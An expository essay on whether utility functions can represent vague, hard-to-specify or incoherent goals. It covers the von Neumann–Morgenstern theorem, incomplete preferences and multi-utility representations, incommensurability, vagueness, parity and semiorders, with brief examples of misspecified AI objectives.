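# Can a utility function represent goals that are vague, hard to specify or incoherent?

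## Utility functions and what it means to represent a goal

A utility function assigns a real number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person, firm or machine prefers. Decision theorists, who study how beliefs and desires should guide choice, use these functions to compare actions whose results are uncertain. They multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each action and rank the actions by their totals. Economists model consumers this way, and many artificial intelligence researchers describe the aims of machines this way too. But people often want things they cannot define, leave some options unranked and hold wishes that conflict. Whether a utility function can represent goals like these depends on what one must assume for such a function to exist, and on what "represent" means.

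### Systems that push the world somewhere

An optimisation process is a system that reliably pushes the world towards some states rather than others, and its goal is whatever it pushes towards. Alex Flint proposes a physical criterion in *The ground of optimization*. A system qualifies if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set (the "basin of attraction") and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. Builders working from a blueprint qualify because they will rebuild a wall that someone pulls down overnight. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A system needs no mind or stated aim to meet the criterion, so a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts, though only weakly.

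Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose definition Flint discusses, instead looks for results that rank high in an agent's preference ordering and would rarely arise by chance. This is of little help when it is unclear whether the system has a preference ordering at all. Flint's criterion avoids that problem but counts some very simple systems as optimisers. *Defining optimization*, a page from the wiki of Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), accepts this consequence, while noting that no formal definition has yet won general agreement. One of its awkward cases is a bottle cap, which hardly anyone would call an optimiser, but which confines water to a tiny fraction of the places it could otherwise reach.

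Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts a thermostat near the bottom of a scale of agency and, near the top, a human who chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for decades. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns a heater on below that temperature and off above it, so the room returns to about 20 after someone opens a window. Nothing in the device compares a room at 15 degrees with one at 25 or responds to a gamble between the two, even though "20 degrees" seems to describe its goal fully.

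Suppose the person is choosing a career. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) describes someone who strongly prefers life in the army in some ways and life in the priesthood in others, and for whom the two are so different that no overall comparison is possible. This person has far more goals than a thermostat and can talk about them at length, but those goals don't determine which life is better.

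### From a ranking to numbers

The simplest kind of utility function, called *ordinal*, records only the order in which someone ranks their options. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and 100, 0 and −8 represent it equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a ranking of a finite set of options has an ordinal utility function exactly when it compares every pair of options and is transitive. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

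A ranking of outcomes is not enough for choice under uncertainty. In an example from another page of the Dovetail wiki, *Values*, going left leaves the world as it is, while going right leads either to something better or to something worse. Knowing the order of these three results is not enough to decide which way to go. Averaging ordinal numbers does not help either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second average becomes 5, which reverses the comparison.

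Economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held, early in the twentieth century, that choices reveal an order and no more. If they were right, expected utility would be meaningless. Frank Ramsey found a reply in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler one in 1944: look at how people rank gambles as well as sure things. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is

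EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … ,

where the p's are the probabilities and u(O₁), u(O₂) and so on are the utilities of the outcomes. The outcomes here have to be complete, in the sense that each one settles everything the system cares about for its own sake. (Schwarz calls an outcome of this kind a "concern".) Otherwise the number would hide a further gamble over whatever the description left open.

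The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with three holidays. A person ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Cardiff, the best outcome, gets a utility of 1, and Amsterdam, the worst, gets 0. The person then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If p is low, the person takes Bangkok, and if p is close to 1, the person takes the lottery. Suppose the person is indifferent between the two at p = 3/4. The lottery's expected utility is then 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok also gets 3/4.

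An outcome outside the original range needs only a small change in the procedure. If the same person likes Dublin even better than Cardiff, and finds Cardiff for certain exactly as good as an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam, then 1 = 1/2 × u(Dublin), so Dublin gets 2. We can use these numbers to predict a choice the person hasn't been offered yet. A lottery with a 40% chance of Dublin and a 60% chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 0.8, so the person should take it over Bangkok at 0.75.

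The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had been given 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4 and Dublin at 9, since each new number is four times the old one plus one. The Dublin lottery would then score 4.2 against Bangkok's 4, so the forecast would be the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zero points and units, but the larger of two temperature gaps is the same on both. A utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit is called *cardinal*. Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on any such scale. But the statement that Cardiff is a third better than Bangkok is true on the first scale and false on the second, and it doesn't describe anything about the person. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. Two travellers can have identical functions even if one would be delighted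 with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the holiday exercise, we assumed that the person values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with conditions on the ranking. Below, A, B and C may be outcomes or lotteries.

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A. If both hold, they are equally good.
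- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some probability p makes the lottery "A with probability p, otherwise C" exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, then "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C and p are.

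The theorem is that a ranking of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes meets these four conditions if and only if it orders the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u on the outcomes. This function is unique up to scale and zero point, so any other utility function that gives the same ranking by expected value equals a·u + b for some positive a and some b. There is also a technical assumption, which Schwarz lists as a fifth axiom, that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is as good as the single lottery with the same overall chances.

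The axioms suffice because every lottery among the three cities reduces to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and a larger chance of the best is better. For example, suppose a gamble gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Continuity supplied a lottery exactly as good as Bangkok, with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Independence allows us to replace Bangkok with that lottery without changing the value of the gamble. The bookkeeping assumption then reduces the result to a single lottery with a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. The 3/8 is also the expected utility of the original gamble, 1/2 × 0.75 + 1/2 × 0. Completeness and transitivity ensure that there is a consistent order for the utilities to preserve.

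Each condition has critics. Continuity seems to require that a person accept some small risk of death for ten dollars, and many people say they would accept none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence faces a harder case, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In his example, one of 100 tickets is drawn at random. Most people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 tickets pay $2,500 and 66 pay $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the second.

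No utility function can produce both answers. If receiving nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse. Theorists still disagree about whether the people or the independence axiom is at fault, since many find the axiom compelling in the abstract but see nothing foolish in Allais's pattern.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are known, as they are with numbered tickets. Ramsey, and Leonard Savage in 1954, gave further axioms under which preferences determine both a person's degrees of belief and their utilities. Schwarz doubts that anyone could regard all of Savage's axioms, or all of Ramsey's, as requirements of rationality.

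### "As if"

The theorem derives a utility function from preferences, but it gives no reason to think that the function exists anywhere inside the system. Levine accordingly says that the ranking behaves "as if" it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. On the orthodox reading, according to Easwaran, utilities are "mere mathematical constructs out of the preferences", so it makes no sense to accuse people of disobeying their own utility functions. If the preferences and the calculation disagree, the calculation used the wrong numbers. On the older and more naive reading, the utilities come first and determine what a person should prefer. Easwaran wants to rebuild decision theory on this older reading, and his version can give no verdict on some pairs of acts.

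Schwarz writes out the argument for expected utility in steps, with the theorem as one premise. The argument also needs another premise, that the resulting function is the agent's *true* utility function, and the mathematics does nothing to support that.

Some systems do contain such a function. Flint describes a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it works its way back to 1.414. One line of the code computes the quantity being reduced. A ball in a valley also behaves as if it were reducing its elevation, but no part of the ball computes elevation. According to *Values*, most things that one might call agents have no genuine utility function and represent their values in some other way, and which ways are possible is an open problem.

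How much completeness demands also depends on what counts as a preference. If preferring A to B simply means choosing A when both are available, completeness holds automatically, because every choice has some outcome. The person torn between the army and the priesthood will join one or neither, and an observer who records that result as a preference has recorded a judgement the person never made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and on that view completeness is a substantial demand.

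Schwarz gives further reasons to distinguish choice from ranking. Someone who is indifferent may pick at random, and the pick looks just like a preference. Offering a choice can also change what a person believes. Measuring the utility of peace in Syria by von Neumann's method might require offering someone a choice involving a lottery between that peace and the ability to play the piano. Anyone who took the offer seriously would have to change many of their beliefs about the world.

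### When a representation is faithful

A utility function can therefore match a system in some respects and fail to match it in others. Three tests separate these respects.

*Fit to known preferences* requires the function to order the options as the system does, and to leave unordered any that the system leaves unordered. The second requirement is hard to meet because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. A single utility function therefore always ranks the army and the priesthood, even if only as equal. It also ranks the thermostat's 15 and 25 degrees and, if it is cardinal, every gamble between them, and these rankings come from whoever wrote down the function.

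*Prediction of new choices* concerns cases that weren't used to construct the function, like the Dublin lottery above. Levine's test of this kind connects the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. A function that peaks at 20 degrees implies that the thermostat will avoid making a cold room colder, but it switches on the cooling whenever the temperature falls below the setting, which makes the room colder still. The function described the thermostat and heater together, in a house wired the usual way. One could make the function fit by redefining the goal as sending current when it is cold, but the function would then have nothing to do with keeping a room warm.

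The strictest test is *agreement with the mechanism*, which requires the function to correspond to whatever produces the choices. Flint compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it there. On a smooth slope, "lower is better" describes both equally well. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball alone stops against it, while a capable robot lifts the ball over. The robot can also be given a new destination by changing a few memory registers, but no comparably small change redirects a ball that only rolls. The thermostat is similarly easy to redirect, by turning its dial, so it contains something that represents its goal. But this is a single setting, which does not assign values to all the other temperatures.

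The importance of the third test depends on the purpose. An economist can forecast demand for coffee without it, as long as next year's shoppers have similar options. But someone who plans to alter a system, or to put it in surroundings where nobody has observed it, needs the test, because the system's behavior will then depend on its mechanism and its past choices may be a poor guide.

### Vague, hard to specify, incoherent

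People complain that utility functions cannot capture real goals, and the complaint runs together troubles that have different causes.

A goal is *vague* when it does not settle how some options compare. In Easwaran's career case, a person may know everything about both lives and still neither rank one above the other nor consider them exactly equal. The person then has a preference gap, so completeness fails.

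A goal can also be definite but *hard to specify*. Levine describes a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a statement weaker than the one the mathematician intended. The mathematician had an exact statement in mind, but the description given to the tool didn't capture it. This violates none of the four axioms. A ranking can satisfy them all, and so have a utility function, even if nobody can write that function down, because the theorem shows only that it exists. If outcomes differ in just twenty yes-or-no features, there are more than a million of them, and the holiday method would need a separate question for nearly every one unless some pattern among the features allowed a shortcut.

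*Incoherent* goals include too many preferences to fit together. Schwarz borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly. Each choice has a sensible reason, but together they form a cycle. To represent it, a utility function would have to assign staying at home a number larger than itself.

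More careful questioning helps the mathematician, whose answers already exist, but not the person with no ranking to report, and it will only confirm what Maurice has already said. In practice, these problems can also occur together. Levine mentions a content recommender intended to benefit users, whose designers leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by time spent on the platform. Material that leaves a user angry or addicted can then score well. Part of this is a failure of specification, since users can often tell that an evening of such material did them no good, and a better measure would take account of that. But there may be no settled answer to whether a person is better off well informed and anxious or calm and ignorant, in which case a better measure would not resolve the question.

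## Goals that are vague or leave options unranked

Someone who is indifferent between two options may behave just like someone who cannot rank them. Both may hesitate and end up picking at random. The difference matters because a utility function can represent indifference, by giving the two options the same number, but not an inability to rank them.

### The small-improvement test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and to whom neither career seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a legal career with slightly higher pay would be better than the musical one, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. But people who find the original choice hard rarely think that a small raise would settle it. If they are right, the careers are not equally good, and since neither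 seems better to the person, the person has a preference gap.

The argument predates Raz's version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ruth Chang later named it the small improvement argument.

Indifference fails the test, because someone who doesn't care which of two ten-dollar bills they receive will prefer one of them if a penny is added to it.

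Ignorance is a little harder to distinguish from a gap. Suppose you can take one of two sealed envelopes and have no reason to expect more money in one than in the other. If a friend adds a dollar to the left one, you still won't know which holds more, but you will take the left one because its expected value is now higher. So a small improvement settles what a merely ignorant person *prefers*, given what they know, but not what someone with a gap prefers. The test can't distinguish the two if it is about which option is *really* better, because the improvement leaves the ignorant person as unsure of that as before. Raz's example is about which career is better, which is one reason philosophers still argue over what it proves.

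Most people could rank the two careers if the difference were large enough, for example if the legal career paid twenty times as much or the orchestra were about to go bankrupt. The test reveals a range of legal careers, some better than others, that the person cannot rank against the same musical career.

### Agreement among several utility functions

A gap also interferes with the procedure that gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4, which relied on the one probability at which the traveller found Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. A traveller with a gap might take Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6, take the gamble when it is above 0.9, and leave the two unranked in between. No probability then makes the gamble exactly as good as Bangkok, so the continuity axiom, at least in the form von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem used, fails along with completeness.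 But the traveller's answers are still orderly, as if one utility function put Bangkok at 0.6, another put it at 0.9, and the traveller had a preference only when both gave the same ranking.

Robert Aumann began to study expected utility without completeness in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the central theorem in 2004. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, state it for a ranking of lotteries that may leave some pairs unranked. The ranking must be transitive, count every lottery as at least as good as itself, and satisfy independence. It must also satisfy a different kind of continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its partner in another, and both sequences approach a limit, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. A ranking meets these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility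 functions such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every function in U.

The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes, but for infinite sets it adds technical conditions on the outcomes and the functions. If functions in U rank two lotteries in opposite orders, the person is undecided between them. If U contains just one function, the result reduces to the ordinary theorem.

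The reason is easiest to see with three outcomes, where we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. For someone who maximises a single expected utility, a straight line through any point separates the lotteries better than that point from the worse ones. Without completeness, the better lotteries fill a wedge with its tip at that point, the worse ones fill the opposite wedge, and the lotteries to the sides are unranked against it. Independence gives the wedge the same shape at every point. The wedge has two straight edges, each corresponding to one utility function. With more outcomes, the wedge becomes a cone, and describing it may take many utility functions.

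Suppose the person choosing a career cares about security and enjoyment, and a separate utility function scores the options on each. A is the legal career, A-minus is the same career with lower pay and duller cases, and B is the musical career. The last column of the table is a weighted average of the two functions, with weight w on security and 1 − w on enjoyment.

| Option | Security | Enjoyment | Weighted average |
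|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 + w |
| A-minus | 2 | 1 | 1 + w |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 − 2w |

Both functions rank A above A-minus, so the person prefers A. Both legal careers are more secure than B but less enjoyable, so the person cannot rank B against either of them. As in Raz's example, A improves on A-minus without settling the comparison with B.

Replacing the two functions with a weighted average adds at least one strict preference that the person doesn't have, whatever the weight w. If w is below 1/3, B scores higher than both legal careers. If w is between 1/3 and 2/3, B scores lower than A but higher than A-minus. If w is above 2/3, B scores lower than both. At exactly 1/3, B ties with A but still beats A-minus, and at exactly 2/3, it ties with A-minus but loses to A.

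No other function would solve this problem. Any function that fits the person's preferences must give A a higher number than A-minus. The closest it can come to leaving B unranked is to give B the same number as both, but then A and A-minus would have the same number too.

A weighted average still reproduces every preference the person has, as long as both weights are positive. Its only failure on the test of fit to known preferences is that it also ranks pairs the person leaves unranked. The average is good enough for a company that only wants to know whether anyone will turn down a better-paid and more interesting version of the same job.

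We can also use the pair of functions to predict new choices. A lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 on security and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on enjoyment. Both scores are higher than A-minus's, so the person should prefer the lottery to A-minus, even though they can't rank B against A-minus.

Some of these predictions are controversial. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a case in which a coin toss decides which of two prizes, A or B, a person gets, and the person cannot rank the prizes. The first option gives A on heads and B on tails, plus a small bonus either way. The second gives B on heads and A on tails, with no bonus. However the coin lands, the person cannot rank the two options' outcomes, so it isn't obvious why the first option is better. Hare thinks the person should still "take the sugar", meaning choose the option with the bonus.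 If the bonus is worth 0.1 on each function, the first option scores 2.1 and 2.6, against 2 and 2.5 for the second, so the theorem also implies that the first is better. Anyone who disagrees has to give up one of the theorem's axioms, or the assumption that only the overall chances of each prize matter.

Hara and colleagues suggest thinking of the functions as several rational selves who must all agree before the person has a preference. But this is another "as if" description. Adding the equal-weight average to the pair of functions would change nothing, because the average ranks one option above another whenever security and enjoyment both do. We therefore can't tell from a person's preferences whether they consult two considerations or three, and the set of functions may fail the test of agreement with the mechanism, just as a single function can.

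Giving each option a single interval, from its lowest score to its highest, doesn't record which function gave which score, and the person's preferences depend on that information. A would run from 2 to 3, A-minus from 1 to 2 and B from 1 to 3. If one option ranks above another only when its interval lies entirely above the other's, A no longer ranks above A-minus, since their intervals meet at 2. If we compare the lower ends and the upper ends separately, A ranks above B, though the person never ranked A above B.

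### Values without a common measure

People may have several utility functions and no way to combine them because they care about different kinds of things. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a single utility function assumes human values are always commensurable, meaning that we could always work out how much of one makes up for a loss of another. In their example, someone must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one with material security but no political freedom. The options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either better. The researchers also cite studies by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

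Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that it is circular to say people reveal how they weigh freedom against security when they choose to emigrate or stay. A utility function is meant to explain and predict choices, and a rate of exchange between income and love explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the choice it is meant to explain. To be useful, a rate found in one situation must predict what the person does in another, and Edmonds sees no evidence that such rates hold in general. The existence of prices doesn't show that they do, either. A marriage can have large financial consequences even if the couple didn't decide to marry by adding them up.

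Edmonds also uses an example from chess. Early in a game, players can't calculate far enough ahead to see which move wins, so they look at the number of pieces, control of the central squares and the time left on the clock. How they trade these off depends on the position and the opponent, and may differ even between two games with the same position and opponent. Edmonds infers that the trade-off is a result of the decision rather than its motive.

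The chess example is weaker than the one about income and love. A chess player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. The indicators conflict because they are rough guides to something the player can't calculate. Someone who wants both income and love doesn't want them as guides to some third thing, so better calculation would not remove the conflict.

For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each of several standards, such as freedom and security. The person then tries to combine these evaluations into one ranking, which may leave some options unranked against each other, and finally decides based on that ranking. They list several mathematical objects that could represent such a ranking. A vector-valued reward keeps a separate score for each standard. A conditional preference network records which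 value of one feature a person prefers, given the values of certain others, and can leave many combinations unranked. They also suggest utilities that are intervals rather than single numbers.

The last step still needs a rule for choosing when no option is best. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, or choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, or choosing an option when no other is better. Among A, A-minus and B, no option is optimal, because none is at least as good as both of the others. A maximiser may choose A or B but not A-minus, because A is better. So a system can use the set of functions to act without a complete ranking, though critics object that a series of such choices can leave it worse off.

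### Do we merely not know?

Philosophers who accept that these choices are hard disagree about why. Much of their debate is about which option is *better*, which may differ from what anyone prefers, but each explanation implies something about whether a single utility function could be correct.

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we know too little to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Forrester (2022), who argues that limits on what we can know make comparable things look incommensurable. Some philosophers offer a related argument from language. They hold that the logic of comparatives such as "taller" and "better" requires that, of any two things, one is at least as tall, or at least as good, as the other. If so, every pair of options has a ranking, and in hard cases we just don't know what it is. A single utility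 function could then be exactly right, and the sensible response would be to assign probabilities to the utility functions that might be the right one.

This view is most plausible when we can say what we're missing, such as how happy the clarinettist will be in twenty years. But the comparison often remains difficult after a person has learned everything they can think to ask about both careers. Derek Parfit, who discussed similar comparisons between poets and novelists, held that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

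Another problem arises if the question is about a system's goals, because we can be ignorant of how the system ranks two options only if something fixes the ranking. For a person, that might be what they would conclude after years of reflection. A thermostat has nothing that could fix a ranking of 15 degrees against 25, so there is no ranking for us to be ignorant of.

### Broome's case for vagueness

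John Broome thinks hard comparisons are a kind of vagueness, like the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. We may know exactly how many hairs he has, but the word "bald" isn't precise enough to give an answer. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome uses a standard theory of such words called supervaluationism. On this theory, a vague word has many acceptable *sharpenings*, or ways of making it precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them and definitely false if it is false on all of them. On any sharpening of "better", one of the two careers is better or they are equally good. But different sharpenings give different answers, so no answer is definitely true.

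Broome contrasts this with *hard* incommensurateness, in which it's definitely false that either option is better and definitely false that they are equal. A set of utility functions can represent either kind. On Broome's view, each function is an acceptable way of making "better" precise. On the rival view, the functions are standards that must all agree before one option is better than another. Both views leave the same pairs unranked. But if law and music are a case of hard incommensurateness, "law is better than music" is definitely false, and so is "either one is better or they are equal". If Broome is right, the first claim is neither definitely true nor definitely false, and the second is definitely true.

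His best-known argument against hard incommensurateness depends on a *collapsing principle*. Applied to "better", it runs:

If X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

In other words, if one of two things might be better and the other definitely isn't, the one that might be better is better.

Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* illustrates the argument by comparing a philosophy job with a range of banking jobs. A banking job that pays $10,000 a year is worse than the philosophy job, and one that pays $1 million is better. If there is a zone of hard incommensurateness in between, its top is surely blurred, since it would be odd if a single extra dollar changed a job from incommensurate to better. A banking job on this blurred edge is definitely not worse than the philosophy job, but it isn't definite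 whether it's better. The collapsing principle then implies that it is definitely better, so it wasn't on a blurred edge. The same reasoning applies to every job on the edge, so hard incommensurateness requires perfectly sharp boundaries. Broome finds such boundaries incredible and concludes that the whole zone consists of vagueness.

Erik Carlson objected with an example about two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are alike except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric. It is unclear whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is therefore definitely not better than Alf, but Alf doesn't seem definitely better than Beth. Broome answered that Carlson was assuming the kind of indefiniteness that the principle excludes.

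Elson found a counterexample that avoids this reply. A traveller prefers large countries to small ones but has no preference between two large countries or between two small ones. Ireland is definitely not large, China definitely is, and France is borderline. The three are otherwise equally attractive. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so by the collapsing principle France is definitely better. For this traveller, that can only be because France is definitely large. Similarly, France is definitely not better than China, but China might be better than France, so China is definitely better. That can only be because France is definitely not large. The principle therefore implies a contradiction, that France is both definitely large and definitely not large, just because France is a borderline case.

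Broome now accepts that the principle is not universally true, but he notes that the traveller's preference is highly contrived and that the example contains no hard incommensurateness, so the principle may still hold in common cases. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker principle, whose conclusion is only that Y is definitely better than X or equally good. It avoids this type of counterexample and still excludes hard incommensurateness, but Broome sees no reason to believe it once the original has failed. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, builds a formal model in which value relations can be both vague and incommensurable. The collapsing argument therefore no longer rules out hard incommensurateness.

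Broome has since put more weight on two other considerations, which he illustrates with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. In occupied France, a student must choose between staying with his mother, who badly needs him, and trying to reach Britain to join the Free French. As the journey becomes safer, leaving seems to come gradually closer to being better than staying. Vagueness explains this, because leaving is better on more sharpenings when the journey is safer. In a zone of hard incommensurateness, every version of the journey has the same standing, since each is definitely neither better nor worse than staying. Broome admits that this is inconclusive and that something other than vagueness might explain the gradual change. The set of utility functions can explain it, because any function that ranks a dangerous journey above staying also ranks a safer one above staying, and some functions may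 rank only the safer one above staying.

The other consideration involves two choices in a row. On Monday, the student can leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. On Tuesday, only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. This is definitely worse than leaving on Monday, although neither choice looks wrong by itself. If the difficulty is vagueness, Broome can say that something went wrong. On every sharpening, either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route, so the student definitely chose a worse option at least once, even if nobody can say on which day. If the difficulty is hard incommensurateness, both choices may have been permissible.

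Chang, by contrast, thinks hard choices are the points at which people may change direction, even at some loss, and that a theory is wrong about hard choices if it always counts such a change as a mistake. She also points out that we can settle a question of vagueness by drawing a line. Stipulating that a man with thinning hair counts as bald settles whether he is bald, but stipulating that law is a better career than music leaves open whether it is. Those who think hard choices are cases of vagueness answer that we remain uneasy about any stipulation because so much is at stake in choosing a career. But Chang finds that the question also stays open when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings, where almost nothing is at stake.

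### Parity

Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Things on a par are comparable, so parity is more than a failure to rank them. If she is right, the small-improvement test shows only that the usual three relations don't hold between law and music.

Chang's main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Her key premise is that one small difference of a single kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart must then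 also be comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo. None of the three usual relations (more, less or equally creative) holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, so there must be a fourth.

Chang's argument has the same form as the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument is mistaken in the same way, because it relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang had anticipated this objection and argued that the phrase isn't vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails. Parity could still be possible despite the objection, but the series of sculptors gives us little reason to believe in it.

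Włodek Rabinowicz offers a way to accept parity without a new kind of preference. On his account, X is better than Y if rationality requires us to prefer X. The two are on a par if rationality permits us to prefer either one. Each rational person may then have ordinary preferences, while different people adopt different permitted rankings. This resembles representing values with a set of utility functions, one for each permitted ranking. A single function could describe one person's preferences but not the values.

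A sceptic about parity thinks an incomplete ranking already records everything that matters about law and music. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Nicolas Espinoza argues that the small-improvement test fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague comparatives. The mathematics doesn't distinguish them either, because it represents an unranked pair the same way whether we call it incomparable, vague or on a par. Chang does think the choice of representation matters in one respect, because she argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, with a mathematical proof, that parity is incompatible with representing values as intervals.

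### Differences too small to notice

Two options can go unranked without any conflict between values, when the difference between them is too small to notice. Someone who likes sweet coffee may not be able to taste the difference between one spoonful of sugar and one and a half, or between one and a half and two, but may easily tell one spoonful from two. In 1956, Luce introduced a structure for such cases called a *semiorder*. It has a single utility function and a threshold, and one option ranks above another only if its utility is higher by more than the threshold.

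Suppose the three cups have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the threshold is 1. The person prefers the sweetest cup to the least sweet, because their utilities differ by 1.2. The middle cup differs from each of the others by only 0.6, so the person has no preference between it and either of them. If we call this indifference, then indifference isn't transitive, because it holds between the first and second cups and between the second and third, but not between the first and third. Hara and colleagues mention difficulties of perception as a standard reason for studying intransitive indifference.

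As with the careers, no utility function on its own can reproduce the pattern, because it would have to give the middle cup the same number as each of the others, which would make all three equal. But the remedy is much simpler than for careers, since the same function works once a threshold is added.

The sugar example also passes the small-improvement test, because the sweetest cup is better than the least sweet, but neither ranks against the middle one. We need two improvements in a row to tell blurred discrimination from a conflict of values. With a threshold of 1, two noticeable improvements raise the utility by more than 2 in total. No third option can be within 1 of both the starting point and the end, so it must be comparable with at least one of them. When values conflict, a third option can stay unranked through both improvements. Suppose the legal career A, which scored 3 on security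 and 2 on enjoyment, improves to 4 and 2.5. The new version is better than A, and A is better than A-minus, but all three are more secure and less enjoyable than the musical career, so none of them ranks against it.

The two cases also differ when lotteries are involved. Someone might prefer the sweetest cup to the least sweet but fail to notice the difference between a 50% chance of one and a 50% chance of the other, because the gap in expected utility shrinks from 1.2 to 0.6. These preferences violate independence, so the multi-utility theorem doesn't apply to them. The preferences of the person torn between law and music can satisfy independence.

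The threshold's implications for the goal depend on why the person wants sugar. If they want coffee that tastes sweet, differences they can't taste don't matter to them, and their goal is only as precise as their sense of taste. If they are limiting sugar for medical reasons, half a spoonful matters even when they can't taste it, and a kitchen scale would show which cup has the less sugar they already prefer. The same choices in a café would be consistent with either goal.

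### Uncertainty and fuzziness

The difference between a goal that is unsettled and one that we merely don't know matters in practice when someone builds a machine to act for another person. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems could learn what people want, distinguishes *uncertainty* about a person's utility function from *fuzziness* in the goal itself. More information about the world can remove uncertainty, but fuzziness would remain even if we knew everything, so someone has to decide how to resolve it.

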